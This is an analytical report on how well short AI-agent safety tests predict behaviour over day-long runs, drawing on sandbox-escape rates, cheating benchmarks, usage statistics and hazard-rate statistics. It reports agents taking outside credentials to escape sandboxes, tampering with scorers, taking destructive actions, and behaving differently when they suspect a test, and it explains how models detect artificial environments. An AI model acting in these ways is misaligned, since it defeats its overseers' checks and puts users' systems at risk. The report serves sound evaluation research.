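But the agent then reaches the decision having done almost no work. It has not spent six hours on an approach that the obstacle could now make useless, picked up passwords along the way, or had a user approve its last 40 requests. Compaction has not yet replaced the exact wording of a restriction with a paraphrase. Any of these might make an agent more or less careful, and a scenario that begins near the decision cannot measure their effect. An evaluator can write an invented history into the prompt, but a convincing one is hard to produce.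 This is part of the appeal of deployment simulation, where a model continues a recorded real session.

### What the published figures count

*Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's broadest behaviour test ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, or about two for each. Anthropic had added real computer tools in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Even so, most of the harmful behaviour involved sexual content, political propaganda and questions about making illegal drugs, none of which requires a long conversation.

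For the newest models, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public safety-test record launched in December 2026, compares how often agents from different developers cheat, including agents built on Google's Gemini 4. The table also includes OpenAI's overview of its GPT-6.2 tests and the UK AISI network, a capability test.

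| Test and account of it | Scenarios | Runs per model | Run length or cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox, in Help Net Security | more than 1,800 | not stated | not stated |
| Gray Swan's cheating test, in its tracker's overview and Faisal | 25 | five for each variant of a scenario | not stated |
| GPT-6.2 alignment tests, in OpenAI's overview | not stated | not stated | not stated |
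| UK AISI's network, in Engadget | 1 | 12 | fastest 5 hours 18 minutes, median about 15 hours |

Test runs of unreported length may have been long, but nobody can convert their results into a rate per hour or per thousand steps. A buyer who plans to leave an agent working overnight needs a rate like that.

OpenAI is still working to cover longer interactions in its tests, along with realistic research workloads and a wider range of scaffolds, and calls this "an active focus of our evaluation efforts". In September it had already revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and a day-long run is one such setting.

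Developers have moved faster on tests of capability than on tests of behaviour. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.2, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, mentions an internal Anthropic benchmark of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. The model solves a clear majority of them. One of the propensity tests in the model's system card covers whether it publishes harmful content to public package registries, where programmers share code. Publishing a package is a single act, which an agent could take in the first few minutes of a month's research or at any later point.

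### Anthropic's weakened sandbox

Most of Anthropic's 1,800 scenarios had no solution inside the sandbox, so an agent that behaved properly had to fail them. Anthropic measured how often each model instead used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%. Two earlier models did so more often, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

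With 1,800 scenarios, 3.1% is about 56 escapes and 39% is about 700. The improvement since Mythos 5 is much too large to be luck. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios, which is too few to rank them.

Applying the 3.1% to a day's work requires a guess about how often an agent meets an obstacle like this. If a run contained ten such obstacles, each with an independent 3.1% chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 27%. Ordinary work probably contains far fewer, so the test is harsher than a typical day in this respect. Most coding jobs can be finished with the permissions the agent has, and when one can't, the agent can usually ask somebody.

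It may be too gentle in other respects. UK AISI found that agents solved some hacking tasks only when given five times as many tokens, and some agents might likewise escape only with a larger budget. An agent that is still looking for a legitimate solution when the evaluator stops the run counts as well behaved. With another five hours, it might have given up on legitimate routes and looked for credentials, or it might have reported that the task was impossible. An escape rate reported without the run length doesn't show whether an agent would never escape or just hadn't done so before the run ended.

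An escape can also do more damage in a long run. An agent that finds a working password in the first hour of a day-long job can keep using it for the remaining 23. Anthropic's figure counts the scenarios in which a model escaped, which is a sensible measure of the tendency to escape but not of how much damage could follow.

In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and more aligned than that of other developers' models. It also reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. The model escaped in 39% of the sandbox scenarios. It is therefore risky to rely on a general verdict, because a model that behaves well on average can still misbehave often in one kind of scenario, and a long run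 may well include that kind.

Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes situations as low. Help Net Security notes that, besides sandbox tests, the company drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, interpretability research and outside testing by UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design. Anthropic supports the rating by listing what has changed since its previous assessment. thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating but worries that this format lets a developer dismiss each small change and keep an argument after it has stopped being credible. This could happen with run length if agents work a little longer with every release, because no single increase would seem large enough to justify redoing the tests.

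### Gray Swan's test of cheating

Gray Swan tests agents in situations closer to ordinary work than those in Anthropic's sandbox. Its cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant of each scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

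GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, the lowest of 20 models, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, and its older Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%.

If every scenario had a single variant, each model would make 125 runs and its score would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, so at least some scenarios must have several variants. The sample is still small. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its exact position among the better models is uncertain, although it is clearly far from the worst.

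In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says it wants cheating rates very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat "many times a day in ordinary work". If a day-long run contained ten independent opportunities, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's score would have about an 8% chance of cheating at least once. The chance would be 34% at Opus 5.5's score and 57% at 8.0%, the lowest score among the Gemini 4 models.

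Independence is a strong assumption here, because an average over 25 scenarios can hide large differences between them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost the same as Opus 5.5. If that model did a job with ten opportunities to cheat, all resembling the same randomly chosen scenario, the chance of any cheating would be 4%, because it would cheat either every time or not at all. If each opportunity instead resembled a scenario picked separately at random from the 25, the chance would be 34%. The risk of cheating during a job therefore depends on how varied the work is, even when the score is the same.

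Buyers can partly get around this problem by looking up the environment closest to their planned work, since Gray Swan publishes results for each one. But these results don't show how an agent behaves in the ninth hour of a task. A model that leaves another team's file alone in a fresh scenario does so when the task is new and the instructions are recent. It may still delete such a file at step 2,000 of a cleanup job, after deleting hundreds of files that nobody missed.

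Gray Swan has some advantages over the developers as a source. It keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and it pays for the public evaluations itself. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

### When a model suspects a test

Scores from both tests are reliable only if agents behave in an evaluation as they would in deployment. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI also tracks metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

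Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. The rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, discovering unethical information and working with high autonomy. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Counting only what models write probably understates how often they suspect a test, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always write that it was aware of being tested.

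This makes the fall in sandbox escapes from 39% to 3.1% harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 may have learned to respect boundaries, or it may have become better at noticing when a boundary is part of a test. Either change would lower the score, but only the first would help customers. Anthropic accepts that the model's increased suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

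Making tests longer could make it easier for models to detect that they are being tested. According to OpenAI, models detect artificial environments partly through inconsistencies in tool responses and invented data, and through obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Inconsistencies become more likely as a run gets longer, because every new result has to agree with all the earlier ones. Thirty tool results form 435 pairs that might contradict each other, and 600 form about 180,000. In a simulated company, the dates, file contents, staff names and error messages must stay consistent across all the results, and one slip can be enough to make the agent suspicious.

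However, a longer test could also make an agent less likely to suspect that it is being tested. In a short scenario, the suspicious obstacle makes up most of what the agent sees. An obstacle that turns up after several hours of dull, believable work stands out less, and compaction may have removed the details that would expose an inconsistency. Evaluators can also use a real code repository and real tools, which don't need an invented history. The jump in suspicion during high-autonomy tasks fits the view that long tests offer more clues, but it may reflect what those tasks were about. The safest conclusion is that a longer test needs a more consistent environment, and that lengthening a poor simulation is likely to make the agent more suspicious.

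Suspecting a test does not always make a model behave better. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models with high metagaming rates respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. Its experiments suggest that what a model thinks is being tested partly explains the result. A model that takes a scenario for a test of persistence or hacking skill, for example, might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

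An agent that wrongly believes its surroundings are simulated has less reason to worry about real people and systems. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent could make the same mistake in deployment, where a messy company network can look as contrived as a test.

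thezvi takes a darker view of the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so that similar scores for a newer model mean developers are losing ground. OpenAI's study gives some reason for doubt. Models that did better in its test also tended to do better in production, even though the rates themselves differed between the two.

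A test like that is useful for choosing between models but much less useful for predicting behaviour over a long run, because the prediction compounds the absolute rate over every opportunity in the day. If a model ignores 4% of warnings in the test but 1% in production, the chance that it ignores at least one of 50 warnings is 87% at the test rate and 39% at the production rate. A test could equally underestimate the rate of a behaviour that models suppress when they suspect they are being tested.

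## How long deployed agents work on their own

Developers can measure how long their agents work in ordinary use because the scaffold records when each turn starts and stops. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from such records. In Anthropic's data, most turns end within a minute or so. People give agents much larger jobs than they did a year ago, and a few reports describe work that went on for days. But of the two figures that most suggest day-long runs, one measures how difficult the jobs were and the other adds up the time spent by many agents.

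### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models through Claude Code and its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. In Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it next stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

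The longest turns changed much more. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. Anthropic would expect this stability in a fast-growing product, since new users tend to give the agent less freedom.

The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. It also infers that models could already work independently for longer than users let them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. If Anthropic is right, runs can get longer after a release without any change to the model, so a test that matched real use on release day could be out of date within months.

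The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holidays may have switched from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The figure therefore depends on who uses the product as well as what the agent can do.

Many turns end because the agent needs something from a person. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access. Agents in Anthropic's weakened sandbox met the same kind of obstacle. When no user is there to grant or refuse access, such as at night, the agent has to wait, give up or find a way around the obstacle.

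A person may or may not have been watching during a long turn. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

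The study has no run lengths for the agents that Anthropic's customers build, because Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. It instead used Claude to classify about a million individual tool calls. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 600 tool calls would include about five irreversible actions, although long runs may differ from the average.

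Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) extends the record to April 2026, using about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. It measures work in actions instead of time. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users who knew their subject well got about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. This is mildly reassuring, because the people who start longer chains of work are also better at spotting mistakes.

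The turn durations and action counts cover only interactive use, in which a person types prompts and reads the replies. Anthropic's later study leaves out non-interactive use, which the company describes as a substantial share of activity. Both sets of figures therefore omit agents started by scheduled scripts, which are more likely than most to work for hours with nobody watching.

The definition of a turn also affects the results. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch analyzes Claude Code logs and treats a turn as a sequence of interactions bounded by human input. If approving an action counts as human input, an hour of work with six approvals becomes seven turns averaging less than nine minutes each. Under Anthropic's definition, the same hour could be a single turn.

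Anthropic's February figures are now nearly ten months old. The decline after mid-January is a good reason not to assume that the 99.9th percentile kept doubling every three months. If it had, it would have reached about nine hours by December. OpenAI's more recent records show agent use growing rapidly, but they measure different things from Anthropic's figures.

### Requests that would take a person a day

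In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex use by having a language model estimate how long an experienced person would need to complete each request without AI. In May 2026, 25.6% of the users in their sample made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours, up from 2.1% in December 2025. The share who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

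The sample was a random 0.1% of people with personal accounts who let OpenAI train on their data. It excluded company accounts and OpenAI staff. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), which summarises the paper, treats the estimated task times as directional rather than exact.

The 25.6% is the share of users who sent at least one eight-hour job during the month. Suppose every user sent 200 requests in May, each with the same chance of being an eight-hour job. If that chance were about 1 in 680, about a quarter of users would have sent at least one. Eight-hour jobs could therefore be a small share of requests even though many users had tried one.

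The eight hours are an estimate of how long a person would take to do what the user asked, so the figure also doesn't show how long Codex worked on those jobs. Codex might have given up after ten minutes.

The largest requests tended to come at the start of a conversation. The first turn was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain work that would take a person over an hour. Users seem to hand over most of a job at once and then ask for smaller changes. Evaluation runs usually begin with one large instruction too, so they resemble the first turn more than later turns, when the agent already has a long conversation history.

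People still often intervene when agents work on large tasks. OpenAI studied the tasks that its researchers gave to agents, using a model to judge whether each had succeeded. Over a recent six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. An agent that completes a task of this size therefore may not have worked on it alone from start to finish.

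### The combined time of many agents

Johnston and colleagues also measured how long Codex was active on each user's behalf. On 11 June 2026, the total for the median OpenAI employee was 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, nearly 88% more than in early April.

An average of 71 hours a day means about three agents were working at any given moment, on average, but it doesn't show how long each one ran. An employee who started one 71-hour run every day would have the same average as one who started 71 one-hour runs every day.

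The totals are also hard to compare with the length of a run because of how they were measured. The researchers counted gaps of up to 30 minutes between responses as working time and removed longer ones, which often meant the agent was paused or waiting for the user. This is a sensible way to measure activity, but if an agent starts a training job in the evening and checks it in the morning, the hours in between may not count, even though the run lasted all night. Like Anthropic's researchers, Johnston and colleagues excluded non-interactive turns.

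Running several agents at once was far more common inside OpenAI than outside it. In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Nearly 29% of staff had at least five working at once at some point that week. OpenAI doesn't limit how much its employees use its models, so their habits are better evidence of heavy use than of most customers' use.

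By October, each OpenAI researcher's agents were working 5.7 agent-workdays per day, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this comes to 45.6 hours. The figure was 11 times as high as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

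Agents running in parallel could also reach this total of 45.6 hours without any run lasting a day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running four or more agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Sixteen agents would need less than three hours each to reach the total, while two would need almost 23 hours each.

The growth since August is also difficult to calculate, because the August and October figures count days differently. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per day of human labour in mid-August, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. Infobae gives the October figure per calendar day. If researchers worked five days out of seven, the August figure would be about 2.2 per calendar day, and use would have grown about 2.6-fold by October, compared with 1.8-fold using the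 unadjusted figures.

Agent use also varies widely between researchers. At list prices, OpenAI puts the median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. The group's average may therefore describe few of the researchers.

Running many agents in parallel has its own risks. A researcher who divides an eight-hour day equally among 16 agents has half an hour for each, and more agents mean more chances for one of them to break a rule. But an agent in a short parallel run stays close to its original instructions and may never need compaction, so short tests predict its behaviour better than they predict the behaviour of an agent that has worked alone for a day.

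### Reported runs of a day or more

The evidence that agents have worked for a day or longer comes from reports of individual cases. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (November 2025) reported that the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI had trained it to continue the same task through repeated compaction.

OpenAI observed these runs in internal evaluations, so they show that a developer can run a day-long test, not that customers used the agent for that long. The announcement describes the agent revising its code and fixing failed tests until it succeeded, but doesn't identify the tasks, give the number of attempts or mention whether anyone intervened. The Decoder also noted the lack of detail and compared the claim with Anthropic's recent statements about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

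The announcement also doesn't report whether the agent broke any rules during the run. A developer with the full trajectory of a successful 24-hour run already has much of what it needs to check this. Reviewing the trajectory would take far less work than setting up a new test of the same length.

By default, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox where it can write files only in its own workspace and has no network access. OpenAI also tells developers to review the agent's work before using it in a live system. The sandbox is especially useful in a long run because it limits the agent even when nobody is watching. A final review can catch bad code, but it cannot undo something the agent did to another system 20 hours earlier.

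Stripe's one-day change with Claude Fable 5 is closer to ordinary deployment because the agent changed a real company's codebase. But the day Stripe reported covers the whole job. An agent could split a change that large among subagents, each of which might run for much less than a day.

Anthropic described a longer project in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026). Claude Mythos Preview worked with one researcher to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. It took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

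A researcher took part, so the 60 hours don't show that the model worked unsupervised for that long. The cost of almost $1,700 an hour also suggests that much of the work happened in parallel. Every UK AISI run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost less than $60 in total, and even with a more expensive model, one agent working through one step at a time would be unlikely to spend so much.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took longer still. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found a solution in 88 hours. That is at most about 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years. The 88 hours are the length of the whole project, and thousands of agents could each have worked for only a few minutes, with ordinary software passing their results to the next group. Neither figure shows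 how often people redirected the work.

Such a project could have some of the problems of a long run even if each agent worked only briefly. Details such as the exact wording of a restriction can be lost when one agent hands its results to another, as they can in compaction. Finding no problems in each agent's own work would not rule out a failure that develops over many handovers.

These cases show that agents can contribute to projects lasting from one to several days. They don't show how common such projects are, because companies are much more likely to announce a 60-hour run that succeeded than one that failed. The cases also concern code and mathematics, and the usage studies give no run lengths for Google's agents or for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Johnston and colleagues describe what two studies of Perplexity's browser and computer agents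 found about what people use the agents for and how much work the agents do, but not about how long they run.

### How ordinary use compares with testing

The available figures share two units, so they can be roughly compared. For the capability tests, the table uses UK AISI's results and the earlier estimates of how long METR's and UK AISI's agents run.

| Measure | Interactive use of Claude Code | Demanding capability tests |
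|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | median turn of about 45 seconds | about 2 hours for an eight-hour METR task, and a median of about 15 hours on UK AISI's hardest network |
| Actions or steps | about 10 per prompt | about 780 in a UK AISI run that uses 50 million tokens |

A typical turn lasts 45 seconds or ten actions, while a demanding test can last 15 hours or 780 steps. That makes the test 1,200 times as long by time and 78 times as long by steps. The figures come from different models and months, but that could hardly explain a gap this large. Even a turn at the 99.9th percentile, about 45 minutes, is much shorter than the fastest run on UK AISI's hardest network, which took more than five hours.

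The longest reported projects lasted 24 to 88 hours, roughly 1.6 to 6 times as long as UK AISI's median run. Capability tests therefore come fairly close to the longest reported uses, at least in duration. The main behaviour tests can't be compared in the same way because their published results don't include run lengths.

A typical turn may also begin late in a long session. If a user sends 30 short prompts over an afternoon, the agent answers the last one with hours of earlier work, or a summary of that work, in its context. The context then resembles that of a long run, although a person has been present throughout, as in a short run. An evaluator who tests only fresh conversations would miss this case, even though every turn is short.

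A 0.1% share can still amount to many turns. Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions contained about 1.6 million turns, at four per session. If 0.1% of them lasted more than 45 minutes, the sample included about 1,600 such turns, nearly as many as there were scenarios in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. At that rate, 10 million turns would include 10,000 long ones, totaling at least 7,500 hours of work. If the agent did something seriously wrong in 1% of those long turns, there would be 100 incidents.

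Turns of more than 45 minutes are probably spread unevenly across users. A few people who give agents large jobs may have several a day, while most users never have one. If these turns were spread evenly, someone who starts 50 turns a day would have one about every 20 working days.

The published percentiles can't show how many turns last a whole day. If turn lengths follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a median of 45 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 45 minutes would imply about six day-long turns in a billion, so there would probably be none in 10 million turns. If instead, beyond 45 minutes, the share of turns that last at least a given time halves whenever that time doubles, about one turn in 32,000 would last a day, or about 310 in 10 million.

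Developers could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the share of runs, including non-interactive ones, that last more than one, eight and 24 hours. They could do this without revealing what any customer was doing. Companies that deploy agents could calculate the same shares from their own logs, which would be more useful to them than an average across all users.

Evaluators who want to see how an agent behaves after a day of work have to set up such runs deliberately or pick them out of the usage records, because long runs are rare in ordinary use. A random sample of 1,800 real turns would contain about two that lasted more than 45 minutes, and would have about a one-in-six chance of containing none. Even if one turn in 32,000 lasted a day, the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including one.

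## What failure-free short tests can prove about long runs

An evaluator usually has many short runs and few long ones. If none of the short runs contains a failure, the evaluator can calculate an upper limit on how often the agent fails in runs of that length. Extending the limit to longer runs requires an assumption about how the risk changes as a run goes on, and the failure-free runs don't help the evaluator choose one.

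### Hazard rates and the rule of three

A failure can be any event the evaluator wants to rule out, such as deleting another team's files. The hazard rate is the chance of a first failure in the next unit of time, given none so far. Adding up the hazard rate from the start of a run to time *t* gives the cumulative hazard, *H*(*t*). To reach time *t* without a failure, the agent has to get through every short interval before it. Its chance of getting through one interval is about 1 minus the hazard in that interval, and the product of all these chances is exp(−*H*(*t*)). The chance of a failure by time *t* is therefore

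1 − exp(−*H*(*t*)).

When the cumulative hazard *H*(*t*) is small, the chance of failure by time *t* is almost equal to it. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 means about a 1% chance of failure, but one of 2 means an 86% chance.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, used the simplest version of this model in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If software receives *K* inputs an hour and each has the same small chance *p* of causing a failure, the cumulative hazard after *t* hours is *Kpt*. For an agent, each step can be treated as an input. An agent that takes 400 steps an hour, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, has about a 1% chance of failing in a day.

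If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to infer an upper bound from the test results. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which all *n* runs would still succeed 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.3% per run.

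Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers in such a trial looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

An agent that sometimes fails can easily complete a short test without failing. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills in exams of 100 episodes and rejected any skill that triggered a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes would pass such an exam 37% of the time.

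Clean records are also much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a model that produces harmful output at a given rate with one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 prompts without a failure, so a clean result is strong evidence that the tested model is the safer one. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the safer model is only 1.3 times as likely to get through them without a failure.

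One way around this is to make each test more revealing. Kaur imagines a testing campaign that would draw harm from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. A single clean result from that campaign gives about as much evidence as 4,400 failure-free prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The campaign's success rates are illustrative, but the comparison is a good argument for tests that actively look for failures, especially when each run takes hours.

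### From two hours to a day

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 two-hour runs without a failure. By the rule of three, *H*(2) is at most 0.003. To extend this bound to a 24-hour run, the evaluator has to assume how *H* grows. A common choice is a power law, with *H*(*t*) proportional to *t*^*k*. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls during the run if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. A 24-hour run is 12 times as long as a two-hour run, so *H*(24) is 12^*k* times *H*(2).

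| *k* | Hazard during the run | Upper bound on failure in 24 hours, after 1,000 clean two-hour runs | Clean two-hour runs needed to bound the daily risk at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | about 1% | about 10,400 |
| 1 | constant | 3.5% | 36,000 |
| 2 | rises | 35% | 432,000 |

The same 1,000 runs are compatible with every row of the table. They all lasted two hours and none failed, so they constrain *H*(2) but not *k*.

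If the hazard is constant, only the total hours matter. An evaluator can bound the daily risk at 0.1% with 36,000 two-hour runs or 3,000 full-day runs, and both take 72,000 hours. If the hazard falls with *k* = 0.5, the short runs need only about 20,800 hours, because they cover the start of a run, when the hazard is highest. If it rises with *k* = 2, they need 864,000 hours, 12 times as many as the full-day runs. The statistical case for longer tests therefore depends on whether the hazard changes during a run.

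A power law is also a fairly optimistic assumption, since it makes the risk change smoothly. Suppose an agent follows a restriction perfectly until compaction removes it from the conversation, which first happens in the third hour. Even a million two-hour runs would then put no limit on the daily risk.

Day-long tests avoid the problem because they cover the whole period. Thirty 24-hour runs without a failure bound the daily risk at about 10%, however the hazard changes during the day. They take 720 hours in total, while the 1,000 short runs take 2,000 hours and give a bound of 35% if *k* is 2. The computing cost may be manageable too. UK AISI's 50-million-token runs cost less than $60 each, and at that price 3,000 runs of about a day would cost less than $180,000. Newer models may cost more, and people would still have to build day-long tasks and check what the agents did.

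The upper bound is cautious. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for a best guess, which assumes a constant hazard and no prior knowledge of its size. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). The 1,000 clean runs add up to 2,000 hours, so the chance of a failure in the next 24 hours is about 1.2%. Over the next 2,000 hours it is 50%, so a company that starts 83 day-long runs has about an even chance of seeing at least one failure.

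Evidence from outside the tests can improve on this guess, but it has to be strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants to show that software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing. To conclude this after only 1,000 hours of testing, the engineer would essentially have to believe it before the testing began.

Both 1993 papers address systems such as flight controls, which must be far more reliable than most agents. Butler and Finelli calculate that to show a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. A 0.1% daily risk is about four failures per 100,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. Testing to that level is expensive but possible. However, if an agent's failure could be as serious as a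 plane crash, 0.1% a day would be much too high, and testing alone could not establish an acceptable rate.

Butler and Finelli add in a footnote that testing is harder if the failure rate changes during the mission. The tester would have to put the system into a state typical of each point in the mission and estimate the failure rate there. For an agent, this means testing it with the files, conversation and summaries it would have after, say, 20 hours of work.

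### Ord's half-life and its critics

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) is the best-known attempt to find how agents' hazard rate changes during a task. Ord reanalysed METR's data on how often agents complete tasks of different lengths. The results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. With a constant chance of failure, an agent would have a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon.

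Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in the data, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

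Ord's explanation was that a long task has many steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-rate model. A new analysis had used a more flexible model, in which *H* is proportional to *t*^*k*, and *k* was below 1 for every AI model. Most values were around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. If safety failures followed the same pattern, 1,000 clean two-hour runs would bound the daily risk at 1.3%, which is lower than the bound under a constant rate.

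That inference has serious problems. Ord's models describe agents that fail to finish a task, while propensity evaluators worry about agents that break rules, often to finish the task. An agent that gets better at recovering from obstacles might fail fewer tasks and break more rules. Ord's models also measure a task's length by the time a human needs to complete it, rather than by the agent's running time.

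Even for task failure, the apparent decline in hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1% an hour and the other half 100% an hour. The average hazard across all runs starts at about 50% an hour. After two hours, it has fallen to about 13% because most of the runs still going are on easy tasks, even though the hazard of each task has stayed the same.

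Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this is a general problem. A curve of success against task length can make the hazard appear to fall when it is constant, or even rising, within every task. More data of the same kind would not help, because the curve would stay the same.

Repeated successes at a short task give some evidence about longer ones. In Zhao's model, two runs at a task of length *t* are as likely to both succeed as one run at a task of length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. With a constant hazard (*k* = 1), succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If *k* is 2, it is as likely as succeeding once at a task of about 85 minutes, so two short successes are weaker evidence about a long task than they would be with a constant hazard.

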